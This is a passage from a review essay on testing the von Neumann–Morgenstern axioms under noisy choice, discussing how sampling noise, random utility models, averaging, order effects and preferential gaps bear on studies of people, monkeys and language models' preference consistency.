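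### How much noise could explain

A curve fails the test if it falls at any step, even from 50% to 48%, so noise alone can make a coherent agent fail. Suppose such an agent's true chances of choosing the seven rungs are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, the numbers Ajayi and colleagues use as their example of a passing curve. If each of the 20 trials per rung is an independent draw, the observed curve will pass only about 40% of the time, and the agent would score lower than 14 of the 16 configurations.

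Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models answered decisively, with most win rates near 0 or 1. This reply is weaker than it might seem. Suppose an agent always means to reject the lowest three rungs and choose the highest four, but gives a stray answer to some fraction of the questions.

| Stray answers | Chance that the curve never falls |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% |

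One stray choice of the lowest rung makes the curve fail if the agent rejects the second rung all 20 times. Noise can therefore cause many failures even when win rates are near 0 or 1.

A better defence is that the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely word each time. Ten repeats of the same question should then give nearly identical answers, so the trials are not independent draws and stray answers should be rare. If the repeats were identical, a win rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and every fall would be reproducible. But hosted models can vary a little even at zero temperature, and the calculation shows how much a little variation matters. The paper defines two checks that would help, resampling the answers and counting only statistically significant falls, but it reports no results for either.

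Even a reproducible fall is not necessarily a cycle. If the model chooses one rung over the outside statement 95% of the time and the next rung 90% of the time, it still prefers both rungs to the outside statement. The random utility model in *Utility Engineering* allows such falls because each outcome has its own variance. Suppose the outside statement has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5. A rung with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 is chosen over it 84% of the time, while a better rung with a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5 is chosen only 80% of the time. Some of the curves that failed could therefore fit the utility model they are supposed to be evidence against.

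The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% is also smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. Each model answered up to 42 questions about the order of each ladder's rungs. If a single mistake fails the ladder, the models passed only 54% of the time. A gap remains for some models. GPT-5.4 with reasoning ordered 85 of the 100 ladders perfectly, but only 58.6% of its curves never fell. Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, show no such gap. It ordered 72 ladders perfectly, and 80.1% of its curves never fell.

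Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would spread failures evenly across topics, whereas the actual failures were concentrated in some of them. Among models with reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. But these three topics account for only eight of the 100 ladders, and religion has just one. Failures from noise would also be uneven, because noise has the most effect when two options are close in value, and an outcome that involves many deaths is rarely close to one about somebody's finances.

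The ladders depend on language models' judgment. Human reviewers found problems in 35 of the drafts, which the researchers then revised, but GPT-5.5 made the final selection. A ladder survived only if GPT-5.5 ranked its seven rungs in exactly the intended order and agreed with that order in at least 95% of paired comparisons. GPT-5.5 also checked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed this check at every step, and the researchers kept another 115 whose results were inconclusive, subject to the other two checks.

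This matters less than it would in a test of whether models share human values, because the question is whether each model's choices are consistent with its own ranking. It does matter if neighbouring rungs are so similar that a model has almost no preference between them. The model could then easily choose the lower rung over an outside statement slightly more often than it chooses the higher one. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and propose a study that compares human and model judgments of the steps.

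Their results are good evidence that forced-choice utilities are less precise than high average accuracy suggests, but weaker evidence of cycles, because the main score combines cycles, harmless dips and noise. The researchers' check on held-out choices points to a real underlying order. They fitted a simple model to 80% of the results and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial where the language model chose the ladder's outcome and one where it did not, the fitted model gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time on average. When the researchers shuffled the rungs' labels, this fell to 66.4%.

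### Two ways of asking about money

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the experiments on bets. They gave language models a short description of a customer's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and asked for the most that customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also showed the models two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent.

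Suppose the model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another. If the first costs $300 and the second $350, the customer gains $100 of value from the first and $150 from the second. The second flight could therefore cost $50 more before the customer stopped preferring it. If the model estimates this increase at $20 when asked for it directly, no single set of dollar values fits all three estimates.

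In July 2026, the researchers asked each of six models 300 questions and repeated each question 15 times. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of product and customer description, and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers in each group. Five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B) failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four.

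Sampling noise is a much weaker objection here than it was for the ladders, because the test estimates how much disagreement the variation between repeated answers would produce and counts only the excess. But a model with fewer failures is not necessarily more consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest average errors for both flights and hotels, so its answers probably varied too much for the test to detect every inconsistency.

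The best-fitting values missed the models' answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The researchers warn against reading too much into this gap, because the hotel questions were structured differently, with only three rooms at widely spaced prices.

The clearest conflicts were between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, they gave significantly different estimates in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. In one to six of the 48, they ranked the offers in opposite order, so a program shopping for the customer would have bought a different product depending on which kind of question it had asked. Within the second kind, comparing two offers directly could also give a different answer from comparing each with a third and adding up the results, although this rarely changed which offer ranked higher.

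The test assumes that the dollar value of an item does not depend on how much money the customer has left. An expected-utility maximiser can violate this, since someone who has just paid $1,000 for a room may value the next dollar more highly. That could explain part of the hotel result, but it explains a $15 discrepancy about a flight less convincingly. The models were also estimating what somebody else would pay, so the failures show that their estimates depend on the question but do not show that their own preferences do. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people's answers might have been no more consistent.

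### Averaging over order and predicting held-out choices

Defenders of the forced-choice method can reply that Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, but averaging can't remove an effect that is the same in both orders. Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair of countries in both directions, and GPT-4o still produced a ranking when it was given no neutral answer.

Averaging over order does not remove the effects of wording either. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (October 2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of baby names, fictional cities or numbers, using 50 paraphrases of one question and presenting every pair in both orders. In the detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paraphrases changed the strength of every preference the researchers examined by more than chance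 would explain. Some of these effects are easy to understand, such as a tendency to pick the alphabetically earlier name when asked which to "put first", but most are not.

Some preferences persisted when the wording changed. Averaged over all 50 paraphrases, each of the five models tested chose the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* were also stable under rewording, perhaps because it is often easier to choose between an asteroid strike and a fall in poverty than between two city names. Wording probably matters most when the model has little reason to prefer either option.

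The second reply is that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's held-out choices well. This rules out the strongest version of the critics' view, that forced choices create coherence by themselves, because the program that answered at random would then have been just as predictable. The order in GPT-4o's answers must come from something in the model.

However, the held-out questions had the same format as the ones used for fitting. A high score therefore shows that the model answers forced choices consistently, but it could still give a different ranking when asked in another way. The students in 1971 also ranked bets differently depending on how they were asked. In the first experiment, 70% of them never priced the safer bet higher in any pair, so anyone who had seen a few of their prices could have predicted which bet they would price higher next. Predicting that they would also choose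 that bet would have been wrong about half the time.

A stronger test would fit utilities to a model's forced choices and use them to predict its answers in another format, such as prices, ratings or choices with a neutral option. If the predictions succeeded, the forced-choice format could not be the source of the ranking. Of these studies, Ford and colleagues' comparison of prices with payments between offers comes closest to such a test. The two methods usually agreed on which offer was better but often disagreed on how much better.

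## Whether an inconsistent answer is noise or a violation

An agent can give different answers to the same question. A holidaymaker offered the choice between Cardiff and Bangkok ten times might pick Cardiff seven times. The vNM axioms do not cover this case, because they describe fixed preferences. On the strictest reading, one changed answer is a violation, since the agent has strictly preferred each city to the other. Hardly any person or animal would pass on that reading, so experimenters allow for some variation. To do so, they need a model of where the variation comes from, and the same answers can pass under one model and fail under another.

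### Three models of noisy choice

In the simplest model, the agent has one ranking of the options and occasionally chooses against it by mistake. The tester decides how many mistakes to allow. A weak test requires the agent to follow the same ranking at least half the time for every pair of options, and a strict test might require 90%.

Another model gives the agent one utility function and adds a random error to each comparison. The error rarely changes the answer when one option is much better, but it often does when the two are close. Economists commonly use logit noise, for which

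P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (EU(X) − EU(Y))))

where s is the agent's sensitivity to differences in utility. If the difference is zero, the agent picks each option half the time.

In the random utility model, the agent makes no errors. For each choice, it draws a utility function from a fixed distribution and picks the option with the highest utility. This could describe a person whose moods change, or a crowd of people who each answer once. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models is a special case in which the utilities of different outcomes are drawn independently. The general model allows any dependence between them. If the options are lotteries, each utility function drawn must also rank them by expected utility.

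### A cycle made of transitive choices

Suppose an agent has three rankings of options A, B and C, and uses each of them a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose an agent picks one of three rankings at random, with equal probability, before each choice: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The agent therefore makes each of those choices two thirds of the time, and its majority choices form a cycle even though every choice came from a transitive ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century that the same thing can happen when three people vote.

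A tester would record a violation of transitivity if they assumed one ranking with slips, or one utility function with added noise, but not if they assumed a random utility model, which predicts exactly these choice rates.

Choice data can still contradict the random utility model. In any ranking of the three options, one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true, since all three or none would make a cycle. The three rates must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. If each rate were 70%, they would add up to 2.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them.

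An agent that tosses a coin for every answer passes easily, because its rates add up to 1.5, the middle of the permitted range. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an agent has preferences, unless it also chooses the same option fairly consistently when a question is repeated.

### Noise that looks like a failure of independence

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked a pair of questions that Lim and Strzalecki restate with small prizes. The first is a choice between an 80% chance of $4 and a certain $3. The second is a choice between a 20% chance of $4 and a 25% chance of $3. Each option in the second question gives a 25% chance of playing the corresponding option in the first and a 75% chance of nothing, so an agent that satisfies independence must prefer the $4 option both times or the $3 option both times.

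For an agent whose utility equals the number of dollars, the riskier option is better by 3.20 − 3 = 0.20 in the first question and by 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 in the second. With logit noise and a sensitivity of 10, the agent takes the riskier option 88% of the time in the first question and 62% in the second. Its preference is the same in both questions, but noise reverses its choice more often when the difference in utility is smaller. An agent with an equally strong preference for the safer options would take the sure $3 88% of the time and the 25% chance of $3 only 62% of the time, which looks like the attraction to certainty that Allais described.

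The agent with a sensitivity of 10 maximises expected utility apart from the noise, but it would still switch between the riskier and the safer option in 41% of tests that ask each question once and count changed preferences.

Under a random utility model, by contrast, rates of 88% and 62% are a violation. Every expected-utility function that prefers the riskier option in one question also prefers it in the other, so the two rates must be equal. The table gives the verdicts for a single agent, assuming that the rates are exact and that the slips model allows slips up to half the time.

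| Observed rates | One ranking with slips | One utility function with added noise | Random expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds | fails | fails | fits |
| A over B 95%, B over C 95%, A over C 50% | fits | fails | fails |
| Riskier option 88%, then 62% | fits | fits | fails |
| Riskier option 20%, then 65% | fails | fails | fails |

The last row shows what Kahneman and Tversky found. One utility function with symmetric noise cannot produce this pattern, because the expected-utility differences in the two questions always have the same sign, so both rates must fall on the same side of one half.

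But Kahneman and Tversky's rates describe a group of people, and a mixed group's rate can cross 50%. Suppose 20% of people like the larger prize so much that they almost always take the riskier option. The rest slightly prefer the safer one, and their sensitivity times utility difference is −1.2 in the first question and −0.3 in the second. They take the riskier option 23% and 43% of the time, so the rates for the whole group are 39% and 54%. The majority choice switches from the safer option to the riskier one, although everybody maximises expected utility apart from noise.

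If 20% of a group takes the riskier option in the first question, logit noise can raise the rate in the second to about 44% at most, whatever mixture of expected-utility maximisers the group contains. For any other symmetric noise that is equally large in both questions, the limit is 60%. Kahneman and Tversky's 65% is above both limits, though sampling error could account for the five points above the second. Noise explains smaller shifts much better than this one.

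### Removing the effect of noise

One remedy is to ask for amounts instead of choices. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people for pairs of valuations. For example, a person might state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of $25, and then the amount that makes a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $25. Independence requires the two amounts to be equal. If errors are equally likely in either direction, people will often give two different amounts, but neither should be systematically larger.

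McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference. They also gave the same people ordinary paired choices and showed that noise could produce the familiar pattern even in people whose valuations showed no sign of a preference for certainty.

Comparing average valuations can mislead because an error in utility does not produce an equal error in dollars. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount, and their true answer to both questions is $16. If an error adds or subtracts 0.2 units of utility with equal chances, their first answer will be $17.64 or $14.44, which averages $16.04. In the second question, the same error has four times the effect on the utility of the stated prize, so their answer will be $23.04 or $10.24, which averages $16.64. Someone comparing the averages would therefore wrongly infer a violation. Counting how many people give the larger amount in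 each question avoids this, but only if each person's errors in the two questions are independent or have some similar symmetry.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method that needs weaker assumptions about noise. It uses response times as well as choices, since people usually take longer to choose between options that are close in value. So the dispute is about which assumptions to accept as well as the evidence.

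Lim and Strzalecki propose keeping the choices but making the two utility differences equal. They replace the 80% chance of $4 in the first question with a lottery that gives a 20% chance of $4, a 75% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of nothing. Compared with $3 for certain, this lottery moves 20 percentage points of probability from $3 to $4 and five from $3 to nothing, the same shift as in the second question. For the agent with a sensitivity of 10, the utility difference is now 0.05 in both questions, so it should take the riskier option 62% of the time in each.

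This test also works for a mixed group, because each member's rate should be the same in both questions, whatever their utilities. If the rates differ, neither added noise of a fixed size nor a random expected-utility model can explain the answers. Noise could still affect the result if people make larger errors on three-outcome lotteries because they find them harder to judge than two-outcome ones. Passing does not prove much, since some agents that violate independence would still agree with expected utility on these two questions. Lim and Strzalecki suggest repeating the test with slightly different lotteries to detect these agents.

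In Allais's original questions, the two utility differences are equal. If noise of a fixed size were the only cause of inconsistent answers, people should switch from 1A to 2B as often as from 1B to 2A. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko's *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* collects 83 experiments of this kind, with 9,152 observations. In one of them, with 236 people and hypothetical prizes in the millions, 43.6% switched from 1A to 2B and 6.8% from 1B to 2A. Noise of a fixed size can't explain so large a difference.

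The pattern is not universal. In another of the studies, which used small prizes, only 10 of 153 students switched in either direction. The effect also tends to reverse when the riskier option moves probability from the middle prize equally to the best and worst outcomes. Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox a fragile finding. Many people violate independence in some questions, but one experiment's results are a poor guide to how people would answer other questions.

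A follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), varied the probabilities and prizes more widely and found patterns that no leading alternative to expected utility could explain.

### Repeated choices by people and animals

The classic evidence against transitivity comes from an experiment that Tversky published in 1969. One of its sets of gambles ran in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar chances that a person might choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles is much more noticeable, so the same person might choose the likelier win there, and these choices would form a cycle.

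In 2011, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and the results of more than 20 other studies. They argued that researchers had often treated a cycle in majority choices as proof of intransitive preferences. The example of the three rankings shows why this is a mistake. Many of the results were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings. This removes much of the evidence that the people in those studies had intransitive preferences, though it doesn't prove that their preferences were transitive.

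Researchers can collect far more answers from each individual when they test animals. In one experiment, three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles on 0, 0.25 or 0.5 millilitres of juice or water, after more than 10,000 training trials. The researchers tested independence with many pairs of questions. The monkeys' majority choice reversed in only 8% of the tests, but how often they chose an option shifted substantially in 46%.

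In a model with added noise, a shift without a reversal is not a violation in questions like Kahneman and Tversky's, because the two utility differences are unequal, but it is a violation in questions like Allais's, where they are equal. The probabilities in the gambles predicted the direction of most shifts of both kinds, which random error would not explain. A model in which the monkeys gave distorted weights to probabilities also fitted their choices better than expected utility did.

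### Gambles and moral choices put to language models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (February 2025), Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They wrote the probabilities and prizes in six ways and collected 60,000 choices. For each combination of language model, set of gambles and wording, they compared an unrestricted model with two transitive ones, the weak version of a single ranking with slips and a mixture of rankings. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence of intransitivity, all for versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

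This result supports transitivity more than most critics of language models would expect, but part of it could come from indecision. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of each pair, so a language model that always picked the first option would appear to choose each gamble half the time. A mixture of rankings easily fits that pattern.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two situations was morally worse. They ran the tests between January and April 2026. Each situation was a one-sentence description of somebody violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers used six groups of situations, from the most to the least severe, and presented all 21 pairs of principles in each group in both orders. They kept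 the two orders separate, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all.

One study did not need to repeat its questions because it measured the probability that each language model gave to answering "1" or "2" before producing any text. This removes sampling error, but it required turning off reasoning and leaving out models that do not reveal these probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude.

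In 36 of the 60 sets, the probabilities weakly fitted a single ranking, meaning that the language model chose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time in every comparison. These included 10 of GPT-5.2's 12 sets and 9 of DeepSeek V3.2's. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking decisively, meaning that the model chose the higher-ranked violation at least 90% of the time in every comparison. Only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings.

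| Language model | Decisive ranking (of 12 sets) | Mixture of rankings (of 12 sets) | Same result in both orders (of 6 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers can look worse than they are because the tests are demanding. If a language model chose between the options in each of the 21 pairs by tossing a coin, its choices would form a ranking only about once in 416 attempts. A ranking appeared in 36 of the 60 sets, which is strong evidence of some order. The number of failures also doesn't show how serious they were, since an agent can fail the mixture test by a very small margin. For example, an agent that picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 97% of the time, fails because its rates for A over B, B over C and C over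 A add up to 2.01, just above the limit of 2.

The effect of order is harder to excuse. In 26 of the 30 combinations of language model and severity group, swapping the two situations changed the ranking or which violations of transitivity occurred. In one group, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. In such cases, passing the transitivity test may not show much about moral values. If the questions listed the principles in a fixed sequence, a language model that always answered "1" would produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and the opposite ranking when the researchers swapped the options.

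Differences between the severity groups are less troubling because each group used different situations. Someone can consistently think that one disloyal act is worse than an unfair act and that another disloyal act is not. Wasson and colleagues also relied on people's ratings of how severe each situation was and which principle it violated, without checking whether the language models agreed.

### What averaging can create

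When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking and fitted a mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, but these averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Gemini fitted a mixture after averaging but in none of its 12 sets.

Two sets are enough to show how this can happen:

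| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 95% | 45% | 90% | A, C, B |
| Set 2 | 45% | 95% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 90% | A, B, C |

The average ranking appears in neither set, because a strong preference in one set outweighs a weak preference in the other. Averaging also pulls conflicting rates towards one half, and a mixture of rankings most easily fits rates near one half, so averaging can hide a cycle. In the example of the three rankings, it created one.

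Averaging is still the right method when each set of answers reflects the same preferences plus an unrelated disturbance, such as the position bias that Mazeika and colleagues averaged out. The result then fairly describes the model's average tendency. But a user sees only one order at a time, and the 26 reversals show that the average may not match the answer they get. A researcher who reports an average ranking should also report how often it predicts the answers in a single set.

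### When a language model plays several roles

Some of the variation may come from a language model taking on different characters, such as a cautious pension adviser in one conversation and a bold trader in another. If a tester pools their answers, the combined set may violate the axioms even though each character's answers satisfy them.

A tester can reasonably treat the adviser and the trader as two agents if something other than their answers identifies them, such as the instructions at the start of the conversation. Following Andrews's advice to fix one role for each batch of questions meets this condition. If the tester could sort answers into roles after seeing them, any record would pass with enough roles, just as any record passes with enough distinctions between outcomes.

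A random utility model seems to suit an agent with several roles, but it assumes that the mix of roles stays the same from question to question. Suppose the agent answers questions about A and B as the adviser, and questions about B and C as the trader. Even if each role has a transitive ranking, the combined answers could fail to fit any fixed mixture of roles. Such changes of role might explain some of the failures that Wasson and colleagues found, though their experiment can't separate them from other effects of wording.

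Whether a developer should want a language model to have a single ranking depends on how the model is used. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of holding one. A mixture of rankings would be one way to measure this. In a setting with strict rules, such as an emergency protocol, a single ranking applied decisively might be better.

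Separate roles can still lose money together. Suppose the adviser would pay $10 to swap a Bangkok ticket for a Cardiff one, and the trader would pay $10 to swap it back. Each is consistent, but if they share a bank account, anyone who trades with both can take $20 from it on every round trip. It is therefore natural to test each role separately to learn how a character answers, but a test of what the whole system can lose has to include everything that draws on the same account.

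### Asking people whether they want to revise

Researchers can also separate mistakes from preferences by showing people their violations and letting them change their answers. Someone who made a mistake should want to correct it, unlike someone who objects to the axiom.

In a 2022 experiment by the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, participants first said whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them, then chose between lotteries, and then saw where their choices conflicted with rules they had endorsed. Between 82% and 90% endorsed each of the standard axioms. When their choices conflicted with an axiom, several times as many people changed their choices to fit it as gave it up, which suggests that most violations were mistakes.

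Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. It presented the axioms alongside opposite and meaningless rules, which could have made the axioms look more sensible. It also offered revisions only to people who had endorsed an axiom and then violated it, so people who rejected an axiom from the start never had the chance to stand by their choices.

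The new experiment, which took place in Bonn in November 2022, left out the strange rules and let all participants reconsider everything. Its main results come from 237 people and four axioms:

- **Dominance:** choose a lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some amount.
- **Transitivity:** do not choose in a cycle.
- **Consistency:** treat two lotteries with the same probabilities and prizes alike.
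- **Branch independence:** if both lotteries give the same prize with the same probability, changing that shared prize must not change the choice. The usual Allais choices break this rule.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About a quarter of the cases fell clearly into one of these two groups, and 70% of those were intentional. The table gives the intentional share for each axiom, and the share when counting only people who endorsed the axiom at the start.

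| Axiom | All participants | Only those who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore comes from which people each study counted. But even among people who first endorsed branch independence, most of the clear violations were intentional. This fits experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in 2024 and 2025, which gave people arguments about their particular choices. Herweg and colleagues report that these participants often stood by choices that broke an axiom.

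"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A tired participant who had rejected an axiom at the start could click through the last stage without changing anything and be counted as violating it on purpose. Only 29% of the intentional cases involved a change of mind about the axiom. The other 71% could reflect either careful judgment or a lack of interest.

The display also affected how often people violated dominance. The main displays showed which prizes the two lotteries would pay on the same draw, so participants could see that the better lottery might pay nothing when the other paid €30. More than half of the participants violated dominance at least once. None of 112 other people did when they saw only each lottery's prizes and probabilities. Participants may have actually preferred the worse lottery because they feared regret, or the display may have distracted them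 from a simple comparison.

Other ways of identifying mistakes do not settle the matter. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods: checking for specific misconceptions, checking for low confidence, and checking for the same pattern in a related task where it was plainly a mistake. The methods gave conflicting results about which risky choices were mistakes.

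Researchers could easily give a language model the same chance to revise, but a changed answer would be hard to interpret because the model might just be agreeing with the person who pointed out the conflict. The Bonn experiment suggests a control, since its participants reviewed all their choices, including those that broke no axiom. If a language model changed its consistent answers as often as its inconsistent ones, its revisions would not be evidence that the original violations were mistakes.

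## Whether a missing preference can be told from indifference

An agent that gives different answers to the same question may be indifferent between the options or have a preferential gap. Only a gap violates completeness, but a forced choice doesn't show which of the two it is. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, points out that an agent with complete preferences could have made any choice from a pair that an undecided agent makes.

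### The small-improvement test

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose someone has no preference between them. If they still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, they were not indifferent. But someone with no preference between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gains an eleventh.

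Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B. If it were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require it to prefer A+ to B. So if its preferences are transitive, it has a preferential gap between A and B. The tester must check that the agent prefers A+ to A, because the test can't distinguish a gap from indifference if the agent doesn't notice or care about the improvement.

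In a forced-choice test, a missing preference can look like a failure of an axiom other than completeness. Suppose the agent always takes the egg with the dollar over the plain egg, but tosses a coin whenever the album is one of the options. A quarter of the time, it will choose the album over the egg with the dollar and the plain egg over the album. Those choices form a cycle, so the tester will record a violation of transitivity. The rest of the time, some utility function fits all three answers. An agent that always chooses the album when it lacks a preference will pass every time.

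### How many trials the test needs

Suppose an agent chooses the egg and the album equally often over many trials. If it is indifferent but its comparisons are noisy, adding a dollar to the egg might make it choose the egg only slightly more often. If the preference is missing, the added dollar might not change how often it chooses the egg. The table shows how many trials of each pair a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level.

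| Egg's share after adding the dollar | Trials per pair |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 9,800 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 390 |
| 75% | about 60 |

Mazeika and colleagues used 20 trials per pair for language models. With that many trials, the chance of detecting a shift to 55% is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. Even if 1,560 trials of each pair show no difference at all, the true shift could be as large as 3.5 percentage points.

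Comparing the two eggs with each other makes the test more efficient. If noise is the same size in every comparison, an indifferent agent should choose the egg with the dollar over the album as often as over the plain egg. If the agent chose it over the plain egg 99% of the time but over the album only 50% of the time, 20 trials of each pair would be enough to show the difference. But the noise may not be the same size, because two eggs are easier to compare than an egg and an album.

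A random utility model can also produce these rates, even though the agent's preferences are complete at every moment. An agent that strongly prefers the egg half the time and the album the other half will choose the album half the time, whether or not a dollar is added to the egg. Yet it will always choose the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. More trials can distinguish a gap in preferences from a weak preference, but not from such changes of taste.

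The version of the random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can also hide a missing preference by giving the album a very large variance. It is therefore worth improving the album as well as the eggs. If the agent always prefers the improved album to the original, the model must give both albums a small variance, which conflicts with the even splits against the eggs.

### Choices across several menus

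Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecision using choices alone. An agent that is indifferent between two options should treat them alike when comparing either with any third option.

*A Madness to Her Method* (2010) recounts the example of a Mrs Watson, who must pick one item for her two children to share. One child ranks the items y, z, x and the other ranks them x, y, z. Suppose she rejects an item only when both children prefer another. She will always take y over z, but might take either item when choosing between x and y or between x and z. If she were indifferent between x and y, she would also always take x over z. Since she might take z instead, she must lack a preference between x and y rather than be indifferent.

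Her choices violate the usual condition for complete preferences, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. She is willing to take z when the alternative is x, and she is willing to take x from all three. The axiom therefore requires her to be willing to take z from all three, but she never would, because y is available. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom requires this only if she would be willing to take z over every item she might choose from the three. She would not take it over y, so her choices satisfy the weaker axiom.

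Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain that a single set of preferences can describe choices that satisfy this axiom. They classify each pair as indifferent or incomparable by how the agent treats other options, so the classification depends on which other options are available. If Mrs Watson's shop sold only x and y, nothing would distinguish a missing preference from indifference.

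The method requires knowing every option the agent would be willing to choose, but a single choice reveals only one. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, addressed this by letting 282 people select several gift-card bundles from each menu. Some participants could also decline to choose. Ok and Tserenjigmid instead use repeated choices and count an option as acceptable if the agent ever chooses it.

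Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that this criterion is crude. An agent that takes x over y 99% of the time counts as having no strict preference, though the other 1% are more likely to be slips. An agent that chooses every option in every menu at least occasionally counts as indifferent among all of them. A language model that samples its answers may give every option some small probability, so a tester would need to set a threshold. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They also prove that some common random utility models behave as if the agent had incomplete preferences.

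### Letting people defer the choice

Another approach is to let people avoid choosing and see whether they will pay to do so. In an experiment by Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, people chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They came to two sessions and could postpone a choice until the second. Choosing immediately earned a small bonus, so anyone indifferent about when to choose should have chosen immediately.

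In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) conclude that preferences were "significantly incomplete". Danan reports that the amount of indecision was stable across lotteries of different riskiness. These results are direct evidence about the kind of lottery the vNM axioms cover, but interpreting them as incompleteness requires assuming that people postpone a choice only because they can't compare the options. Someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait if they expected their tastes to change or wanted time to work out which option they preferred.

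Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, also let some people defer at a small cost and made others choose. People who could defer made more consistent choices. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences better explained the behaviour of most people who did not fully fit rational choice. This suggests that forcing people to choose when they have no preference can make their choices inconsistent. But according to Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, some participants also seemed to be learning their preferences during the experiment.

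### Letting people leave the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people bets on two urns of 100 red and black balls. A bet paid €15 if the ball drawn was the person's chosen colour. One urn had a known mix, which changed by five balls from one question to the next, over 21 questions. The other had an unknown mix that stayed the same. People could choose either urn or answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

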